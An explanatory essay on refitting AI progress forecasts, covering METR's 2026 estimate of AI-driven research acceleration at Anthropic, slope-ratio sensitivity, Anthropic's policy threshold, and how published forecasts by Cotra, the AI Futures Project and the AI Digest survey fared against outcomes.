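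### Accounting for a changed forecast

When a published forecast changes, readers need to know whether the cause was a change in AI models or in the measurements. A forecaster can show this by updating the forecast for each separately.

Suppose that in early January 2026 a forecaster predicted the best time horizon for 24 November, a year after the release of Opus 4.5. The forecast started from the latest model and used the slope of a line through the six models in the earlier table. The next table shows how the forecast changes with METR's revisions and the arrival of Opus 4.6. For simplicity, the table omits GPT-5.2, which held the record between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and applies the March correction only to Opus 4.6.

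| Step | Doubling time | Forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast on the old suite | 172 days | 21 hours | – |
| Use the new score for Opus 4.5 as the starting point | 172 days | 23 hours | +11% |
| Refit the slope to all six new scores | 137 days | 34 hours | +46% |
| Start from Opus 4.6, at 14.5 hours | 137 days | 64 hours | +88% |
| Refit the slope with Opus 4.6 | 130 days | 69 hours | +9% |
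| Correct Opus 4.6 to 12 hours and refit | 132 days | 56 hours | −19% |

The forecast rose from 21 to 34 hours before any new model entered the data. The forecaster could report the total rise of 1.41 doublings as +0.91 from the new model's score, −0.13 from remeasured scores at the starting point, and +0.63 from the changed slope. Remeasurement also accounted for about four-fifths of the slope's contribution. Someone who saw only the doubling time fall from 172 to 132 days might wrongly conclude that Opus 4.6 was the main reason.

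The size of each contribution depends on the order of the steps. For instance, a steeper slope adds less once the forecast starts from a later model. So the forecaster should choose an order in advance and keep to it.

This accounting is possible only if the forecaster stores every data vintage, a dated copy of the scores at the time of each forecast. It should include the confidence intervals and the versions of the tasks and analysis software. METR's public repository contains the data for both the 170-task and the 228-task suites. Testers can also make comparisons easier by running old models on new tasks while those models are still available. METR did this for one version of GPT-4 and for o1-preview before OpenAI withdrew them.

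A change of suite is also a reason to refit immediately, even for a forecaster who normally refits once a year. The 23-hour forecast in the table combines the old suite's slope with the new suite's level. A similar mismatch probably hurt the output forecasts from Kolasa and Rubaszek's never-refitted model. Every forecast should also name the suite that will be used to check it. The 56-hour forecast is far above the 16-hour limit of the 228-task suite, so nobody can properly check it on the suite used to make it.

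## METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

Public scores cover only the models that AI companies release. Anthropic also tests models it keeps for internal use and combines the results into the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The slope of this series matters because Anthropic has promised extra precautions once AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one.

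At Anthropic's invitation, METR staff studied the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees from 12 August to 29 October 2026. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimated that the AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR also gave a broader judgement, separate from this estimate. Most of the staff on the project believed that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary. This wider range expresses the staff's view of all the evidence, including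 data that they couldn't publish. It isn't a confidence interval, though some commentators call it one.

### Four estimates in three months

Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the podcast host Rodriguez says METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

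Before METR's estimate of 1.9, Anthropic published further estimates in its system cards, the documents that describe its tests of each new model. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports them as at least 1.5 in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the card for a smaller Haiku model.

These figures don't show that the acceleration was growing, because the 1.5 was a lower bound and all four figures lie within METR's interval. The step from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding recent internal models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. With public models alone, thezvi notes, one could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single step up and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

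Unreleased models also have no release date, so the forecaster has to date them another way. Suppose the forecaster dates the old models by their release and the new ones by the end of their training, typically two months earlier. A year's progress would then appear to take ten months, and the slope would look 20% steeper even if the rate of progress had not changed.

### How a slope ratio is calculated

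A slope ratio divides the slope after a bend in the trend by the slope before it. If the new line starts from the old one at the bend, and the newest model lies e points above the old line T years later, then

ratio = 1 + e / (b · T)

where b is the old slope in points a year. A given lead over the old trend therefore implies a higher ratio if the bend came later.

Anthropic's figures from spring 2026 show how much this matters. A line through its eight frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, rose 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, released two months later, scored 5.8 points above the line. The middle column of the table shows the ratio that this one model implies for different bend dates. The last column shows the same for October 2026, assuming the frontier was then 12.2 points above the old line, the lead that METR's ratio of 1.9 implies a year after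 the bend.

| Date of the bend | Ratio in April 2026 | Ratio in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| October 2025 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| February 2026 | 3.6 | 2.3 |

Six more months of data narrowed the range a great deal, but the choice of date still determines whether the ratio is above or below 2. October 2025 has some support apart from the scores, since Claude became able to write code on its own for hours at about that time, as Rodriguez points out. But Opus 4.6 came out four months later, and Anthropic still treated it as part of the old trend. A confidence interval calculated for a fixed date leaves out this uncertainty.

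The slope ratio also depends on which models are included. Claude Opus 4.7 came out after Mythos Preview and scored only 1.0 point above the old line, well within the usual scatter. Anthropic left it out of the ratio because it didn't beat Mythos. With a bend in October 2025, Opus 4.7 alone would have given a ratio of about 1.1. Excluding it makes sense if the aim is to track the company's best model, but a reader who used the steeper line to predict the next commercial release would have overestimated its score.

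Finally, the ratio depends on the baseline. If the baseline slope were a quarter steeper, METR's 1.9 would fall to 1.5. The baseline in METR's broader judgement starts in March 2024, just before the bend that Epoch AI found in public scores in April 2024, so it consists almost entirely of a period when progress was already faster. An earlier start would probably lower the baseline slope and raise the ratio. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* quotes another passage, in which METR compares the past year with the two years from October 2023.

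Errors in the baseline also help explain why METR's interval extends further above 1.9 than below it. If the estimated old slope is 20% too low, the ratio is 25% too high, but if the slope is 20% too high, the ratio is only 17% too low.

### A bend, a jump or a curve

METR repeated its analysis with different statistical methods, different sets of benchmarks and some AI models left out. According to Rodriguez, almost every version still showed progress at about twice the old pace. These checks make it unlikely that a single unusual benchmark or model produced the result. They do less to answer the philosopher Toby Ord's objection.

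Ord argues that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he estimates from the scores that progress is about 1.4 times as fast as before. Leaving Mythos out of the fit wouldn't address his argument, because later models could keep the benefit of the jump and so still lie above the old trend line.

The figures from spring give a rough check on Ord's reading. At 1.9 times the old slope, a year's progress is 25.8 points. If 5.8 of those were a one-off jump, the remaining 20 points correspond to a ratio of 1.5, close to his figure. But the jump can't explain all of the acceleration. If Anthropic had returned to its old pace straight after Mythos, its lead over the old trend line would have stayed at 5.8 points, and the ratio would have fallen to 1.4 by October even without subtracting the jump.

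METR acknowledges that it may have erred in the other direction, by giving too little weight to signs that some growth rates had recently risen further. A line with one bend can't show such a rise, because its slope after the bend is constant. If the pace had instead risen steadily from the old rate in October 2025, an average of 1.9 times the old rate over the year would mean a pace of 2.8 times the old rate by the end of it.

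All three descriptions fit the same total gain over the year, but they lead to very different forecasts:

| Form of the trend since October 2025 | Pace in October 2026, relative to the old one | Gain in the following year |
|---|---|---|
| One bend | 1.9 | 26 points |
| A bend and a one-off jump of 5.8 points | 1.5 | 20 points |
| A steadily rising pace, which goes on rising | 2.8 | 50 points |

The forecast for the following year thus depends much more on the form of the trend than on whether the latest refit gives 1.7 or 1.9. The dates and scores of individual models could help distinguish these forms, but a handful of models in one year would not be enough to do so reliably.

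The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence other than the test scores, which were the main part of the analysis that Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR likewise says that the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Shlegeris may well be right, but readers would have to accept the estimate on evidence they can't inspect.

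### A slow baseline and easily graded tasks

METR says it could be overstating the acceleration, partly because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when measured against other companies' models instead of its own past models. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals had. Todd had made a similar point about Mythos, noting that Anthropic had previously been behind on the ECI.

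If Anthropic was catching up with its competitors, the steeper slope would be real but temporary. A company can copy or rediscover what its competitors already know faster than it can find something new, but that advantage ends once it has caught up. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and was convinced. His check makes the result less likely to be purely an artefact of Anthropic's internal scoring, but it is weaker evidence about how long the new pace will last.

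The AECI also consists mostly of tasks that a program or a language model can grade. METR limits its conclusion to such well-specified tasks and says the acceleration may not extend to "messy" work that is harder to define. But METR found signs that the index had sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects. For example, progress on mathematics benchmarks has not sped up much, while AI has begun to solve famous open problems. So the slope ratio may overstate or understate the acceleration in practical ability.

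### What caused the speed-up

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. If compute grows by the same percentage every year and capability depends on its logarithm, capability follows a straight line on the AECI. Compute would bend that line upward only if its growth rate rose. METR's conclusion is compatible with Ord's point, because compute can follow a steady trend over several years while rising in big steps from one model to the next.

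Some critics think growing inputs explain more than METR allows. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* mentions sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least one of them argued that spending on compute appears to drive Anthropic's progress and is growing even faster than its capabilities. Computing power for experiments, new staff and better data could also have contributed. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. According to Rodriguez's summary, METR thinks a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted.

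By October 2026, METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. The estimate is subjective, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. The public evidence is mostly staff reports and measures of output, and neither is easy to convert into a trend slope.

In informal polls and interviews, employees who used the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. According to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*, METR considers this figure unreliable. In its earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) also found that a staff survey provided little information about the overall risk, because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

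Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, based his estimate on code output instead. Anthropic said its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If a line of code was worth as much as before, every economic model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

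Even a correct figure for output would not measure progress, because research also needs computing power and time for experiments to run. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which researchers must work about eight times as fast for overall progress to double. Kwa's minimum of 2 is far below that threshold, and the self-reported 12 is above it. These measures support the claim that AI is helping, but they can't confirm how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

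The share matters for the forecast because a one-off increase in model size adds nothing more after it has happened, while AI assistance can grow as the models improve, which would make the trend steeper still. METR found no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

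### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's full report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Xataka, this included estimates of the speed-up in training, how much progress came from compute, data and algorithms, and forecasts for future models. Outsiders therefore can't use the full evidence to re-estimate the trend with their own choice of bend or baseline. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

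Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions on the day the report came out. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He adds that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that is hard to quantify.

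He has a stronger reason to withhold the causes than to withhold the scores. A dated table of AECI values with uncertainties would let others test the slope ratio while revealing little about how Anthropic trains its models.

### A policy threshold on an estimated slope

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. One of its thresholds is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which Rodriguez paraphrases as two years of progress in one. By that point, Anthropic plans to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development and to have made its models harder to steal.

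A few days before METR's report, Anthropic told prospective investors in an amended stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this definition. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already, based on her reading of the report and the policy. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said the same in a later filing, citing the current pace and what it expected from its next models. The company said it was still evaluating the implications.

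An estimate of 1.9 with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't by itself settle whether progress has doubled. The answer depends on a rule for uncertainty:

| Rule for declaring the threshold crossed | Crossed? |
|---|---|
| The whole interval is above 2 | No |
| The best estimate is above 2 | No |
| The chance of a ratio above 2 is at least 25% | Yes |
| Any part of the interval is above 2 | Yes |

If the interval describes a skewed bell curve around 1.9, the chance that the true ratio exceeds 2 is roughly 40%. Taking precautions at that point is worthwhile if taking them too late would be more than 1.5 times as harmful as taking them too early. Anthropic's statement in August that the speed-up was below 2 may have been literally correct at 1.97, but a gap of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate.

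A rule could also count only the acceleration "attributable to AI". If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, only 0.72 of the extra 0.9 counts, and the ratio due to AI is about 1.7. At that share, total progress would have to reach 2.25 times the old pace before AI's contribution alone doubled it. Such a rule requires an estimate of AI's share as well as the slope, and the estimate of the share is much less certain.

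The baseline should have fixed dates. Suppose Anthropic always compared the latest year with the two years before it, and the pace stayed at 1.9 times the old one from October 2025 onwards. The ratio would be 1.9 in October 2026, 1.3 a year later and 1.0 the year after that, so the company would appear to have moved away from the threshold without slowing down. With a baseline that ends in October 2025, the ratio would stay at 1.9. If Anthropic later corrected the scores or changed the benchmarks, it would need to recalculate the slopes on both sides of the bend.

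A threshold also needs a refitting schedule, because one new model can move an estimate this close to 2 above or below it. A company that chose when to refit could wait for a convenient result. Anthropic could avoid this by committing to refit every quarter and whenever a new frontier model finishes training, and by stating whether a later estimate below 2 would cancel the precautions. The refits should not wait for a release. Model 2 finished training in July 2026 and was still unreleased when METR published its report, so a rule that counted only released models would have left it out of the estimate for more than three months while Anthropic's researchers could already use it.

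## Published AI forecasts checked against outcomes

Researchers running a backtest can try every refitting rule on the same data, but a forecaster who publishes has to pick a slope before the next model comes out. A few forecasters of AI progress have published dated numerical forecasts and later explained what they got wrong.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any model would have at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The leading model then, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours, after a correction in March. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her forecast now felt much too conservative. With ten months left in the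 year, she no longer found it plausible that AI agents would fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December.

She had started from a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, and added a little in case growth had sped up. Afterwards she calculated what other slopes would have given from a five-hour start on 1 January. She also noticed that the start date should have been 24 November, when Opus 4.5 came out. The last column uses that date.

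| Growth rate from | Doubling time | End of 2026, Cotra's sums | End of 2026, counting from 24 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours | 19 hours |
| 2024 onwards | 118 days | 43 hours | 53 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours | 68 hours |

Cotra concluded that she would probably have done better to use only the previous year's growth to forecast the next year.

Opus 4.6 is weak evidence for that conclusion because it came out 73 days after Opus 4.5, too soon for the predictions of the three growth rates to diverge much. Starting from Opus 4.5's revised score of 5 hours 20 minutes, the rates predict 6.8, 8.2 and 8.6 hours for Opus 4.6. All are below METR's point estimate but within its interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee wrote in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

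Re-anchoring Cotra's forecast to the newest level, 12 hours on 5 February, would have raised it without any change of slope. From that level, the long-run rate gives 35 hours by the end of the year, and the 2025 rate, the fastest of her three slopes, gives 102. Her new guess was over 100 hours, which roughly matches the result from the 2025 rate.

METR's old task suite never measured a model with a time horizon above 24 hours. The last model tested on it, Claude Mythos Preview, reached roughly 16 hours, the edge of the measurable range, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. The critic Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that the suite still had plenty of room to measure progress at an 80% success threshold instead of 50%. The suite could have provided a firmer check if Cotra had also forecast the 80% horizon.

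### Testing the one-year rule on earlier years

Cotra proposed her rule after a forecast error that the rule would have reduced, so it needs to be tested on other years. METR's revised scores allow a rough test. The record time horizon was about 30 seconds at the end of 2022 (GPT-3.5), 3.6 minutes at the end of 2023 (GPT-4), 40 minutes at the end of 2024 (o1) and six hours at the end of 2025 (GPT-5.2). The table compares forecasts that repeat the previous year's growth with forecasts that continue the average growth since GPT-2 in early 2019.

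| Forecast for the end of | Repeat the last year | Average since 2019 | Actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 26 minutes | 9 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | 7.4 hours | 2.2 hours | 6 hours |

The one-year rule was far more accurate both times. But METR only introduced the measure in 2025, and the long-run average does better on METR's older scores. On the original suite, GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes at the end of 2023. From there, the one-year rule forecasts 2.4 hours for the end of 2024 and the long-run average forecasts 26 minutes, which is much closer to the actual 40 minutes.

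The rule's forecast also depends on which model is first in the window. A line through only the record-setting models released in 2023 would connect two versions of GPT-4, at 3.5 and 3.6 minutes, and would have predicted almost no progress in 2024.

At least one experienced forecaster was misled by recent data in the other direction. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 quite plausible. When it didn't come, he lowered his odds that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, as he explained in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's estimate for Anthropic that autumn was far higher.

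### What 421 people expected of 2025

Cotra and Greenblatt themselves chose which forecasts to revisit. A survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, avoids this problem because it fixed the questions in advance. Around the start of 2025, it asked 421 people to forecast AI progress that year, and Epoch AI reviewed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. These are the median forecasts for five benchmarks. The starting scores include results from o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

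| Benchmark | Starting score | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing Python software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters did well on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, and underestimated scores on Cybench by 20 points. Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld result as 66.3% and called the forecast fairly close, but its later correction increased the error from 6 points to 13.

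Percentage points understate errors near the top of a scale. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast of 88% implied 7.3 solved tasks for each failure, but models achieved 4.2, so the forecast was too high by a factor of 1.7. On OSWorld, the forecast implied 1.5 and models achieved 2.6, so it was too low by about the same factor.

Respondents' reasons are more useful than the scores for deciding when to change a trend. On Cybench, some respondents ignored the existing trend because the tasks looked hard. Others expected companies to avoid publishing scores that might suggest dangerous hacking abilities. On SWE-bench Verified, several argued that scores climb quickly in the steep part of an S-curve, so they forecast scores close to the likely ceiling of about 90%. Adjusting the trend made the forecast worse on both benchmarks, though only a few dozen people explained their reasoning.

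The survey also gave respondents outdated starting points. For a few weeks, it listed the best SWE-bench Verified score as 55%, before o3 raised it to 71.7%. The old figure probably lowered some forecasts, which brought the median closer to the outcome because it was still too high. Old data made the revenue forecasts less accurate. The survey gave the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. The median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion.

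Epoch AI puts the true starting figure at about $6.4 billion. If the median forecaster had applied the same growth factor of 3.4 to that figure, the forecast would have been about $22 billion. The outdated starting figure therefore explains almost half of the miss on a log scale. The rest is because revenue grew faster than forecast, by a factor of 4.8.

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Cotra ranked third of 421 respondents, so a lack of forecasting skill doesn't explain her inaccurate forecast a year later. Each respondent took the survey only once, so the results can't show whether people who kept revising their trend slopes did better than those who didn't.

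### The AI Futures Project changes its mind three times

The AI Futures Project has revised its published forecasts every few months and explained the changes. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The project's later models forecast several milestones, including an automated coder and a superhuman AI researcher. An automated coder is capable enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A superhuman AI researcher could replace the company's human researchers as well.

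The group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) starts with METR's trend and a guess at the time horizon an automated coder would need. It then adjusts the trend for slower growth in computing power, AI's help with research, and the possibility that each doubling gets easier. The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. The group attributed this mainly to better modelling of how AI speeds up research, which had changed its views more than new data had. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, then moved his own median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model.

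Within a few months, the forecasts moved back toward earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lowered the assumed doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount.

On a simple exponential trend, the change in slope could explain most of that shift. Suppose the horizon must double ten more times to reach an automated coder, from five hours to about 5,000, or two and a half working years. Cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5 would bring the date forward by 10 months, and cutting it to 4 would bring it forward by 15.

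The faster slope probably came partly from revised data. METR had just changed its task suite, which shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 by about the same amount, mostly because old models received new scores. The forecasting group also had new evidence from Opus 4.6. A reader who saw only the new date for the automated coder could not have told how much of the change came from each.

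The latest revision came on 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's figures to calculate that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In August, they had considered this very unlikely so soon, and even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had given it a probability below 4%. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of one before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

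| Revision | Effect on forecasts | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coding 3 to 5 years later | Changed model |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder over a year earlier | Faster slope, from remeasured and new scores |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 instead of about 2029 or 2030 | METR's estimate for Anthropic |

The group kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's figure, which moved its median date for a superhuman AI researcher to February 2027. When it also required the simulations to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because growth from May to November was then less steep than in most of the remaining simulations. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The choice of method therefore changed the date by more than a year, even with the same new evidence.

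METR's figure is uncertain, so the surprise may be smaller than it looks. If the total acceleration was only 1.3, which would not have surprised METR's staff, then AI's share could not have reached 1.7 and the August forecasts would have been reasonable.

The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought many of the November revisions came from people "fixing their failure to update previously", since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid progress for months. If he is right, the forecasters had waited for a trusted summary of evidence they already had, and the size of the November change is a poor measure of how much happened that month.

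### Grading the *AI 2027* scenario

None of the milestones has arrived yet, so earlier forecasts of them can only be compared with later ones. The *AI 2027* scenario also contained predictions for 2025 that can already be checked. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, they raised this to about 75% in July. SWE-bench Verified was again one of the larger misses. The scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%.

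The grade depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58% to 66% when they averaged over categories of prediction, but a mean of 75% and a median of 84% when they counted each prediction once. For the time horizon, it is also unclear what the original forecast was, because their published graph contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace shown on that graph, but 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model behind it. This suggests that forecasters should archive their forecast curves as well as their scores.

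In February the group judged overall progress to be slower than the scenario. In November it put AI's contribution to the pace of research five months ahead of the scenario. The two judgments cover different quantities, so they don't contradict each other, but a forecaster who used the February grade to rescale every date in the scenario would have moved the dates later just before new evidence favored earlier ones.

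Forecasts based on computing power are a cleaner example of re-estimation. In 2020 Cotra estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need and when companies could afford it. Her median forecast was around 2050. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of her premises have held up, but the date now looks about twenty years too late. The researcher Tom Davidson built a similar model that let AI speed up its own development. His model gave a date of about 2040. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that Davidson's model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on computing power and algorithms. Refitting the model without changing its structure thus moved the date about a decade earlier, as much as the change in structure from Cotra's model to Davidson's had.

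### Naam's objection

The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* in November 2026 that benchmark trends have become a poor guide to what AI can do at work, however carefully forecasters refit them. OpenAI and Google had begun to publish how often their AI agents complete internal research tasks. By Naam's calculation, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from ECI scores to METR's scale give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

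If that gap were constant, it would delay forecasts without changing their slope. A factor of 33 is five doublings, so the delay would be about 22 months at METR's January doubling time of 131 days. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trends implied.

The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allow a rough check. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. One can draw METR's S-shaped curve through the two rates for each month, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric middle of each range:

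| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

These results offer some support to both Naam and his opponents. The 50% horizon rose 2.6-fold in seven months, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The curve of success rate against task length became flatter because agents improved a great deal on long tasks and, by implication, only a little on short ones. The 80% figures are less reliable because they are far below two hours, the length of the shortest tasks in the data.

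Even the 50% horizon grew more slowly than benchmarks would suggest. OpenAI's frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the ECI, according to an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At five points per doubling, that is one doubling every 3.7 months. So the gap does seem to be widening, as Naam argues, but slowly at 50% success.

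The best reply to Naam is that OpenAI's series doesn't measure a fixed set of tasks. The iXBT article reports the company's warning that researchers may have changed what they delegate as the agents improved. If they now delegate vaguer and harder work of the same length, the figures understate progress. The figures could also overstate progress if researchers now delegate more of the work that agents do well. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of those to write code for running finished models. Moving a tenth of all assignments from the second kind to the first would raise the average success rate by more than five percentage points even if the agents hadn't improved.

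Part of the difference in level is also to be expected, because METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam accepts that a specialist may be up to ten times as fast. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt put the gap between METR's tasks and work inside AI companies at two to three times and didn't think it was growing rapidly. OpenAI's data, released after he wrote, fit his view of the gap's growth better than his estimate of its size.

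The evidence on open-ended research favours Naam. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original authors rejected both resulting papers. The agents had dropped promising ideas after testing them on poor data and had answered criticism by adding caveats. However, two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them.

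Agents may still speed up research without finishing such projects alone, provided that people can check their work with little effort and try again. Forecasting unaided work therefore requires a different data series from forecasting the pace of AI research, and refitting the time-horizon trend more often will not make it measure either one.

### Few forecasters with the same evidence

Most of the people in these episodes know one another and read the same sources. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls them "a small world" and names METR's partly redacted report as the main reason for the alarm in November. Cotra works at METR. Lifland and Kokotajlo based their revision largely on METR's figures, and Lifland also commented on a draft of Epoch AI's review of the survey.

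Agreement within such a group adds little. If n forecasters have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ between any two of them, averaging their forecasts reduces the error only as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

independent forecasts would. Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 1.2 independent ones. The correlation seems to have been high in 2026, since Cotra, Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and, according to Zvi, METR's own staff all expected less acceleration than METR found.

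Forecasters also choose when to review their forecasts. Cotra reviewed hers ten months early because Opus 4.6 had surprised her. If the model had scored seven hours, close to the long-run trend, she would have had little reason to write a review, and nobody would have recorded that the old slope had predicted well. Published lessons therefore come disproportionately from periods when the trend changed, which is when recent data look most valuable.

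The AI Digest's survey is less open to this bias because Epoch AI reported the result for every benchmark, including those where the median forecast was almost exactly right. But the survey covers only one year, and its five benchmarks tend to rise together. The forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher can be checked at the end of 2027, but they will be hard to grade because the definition depends on whether a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI, and outsiders may not be able to tell.
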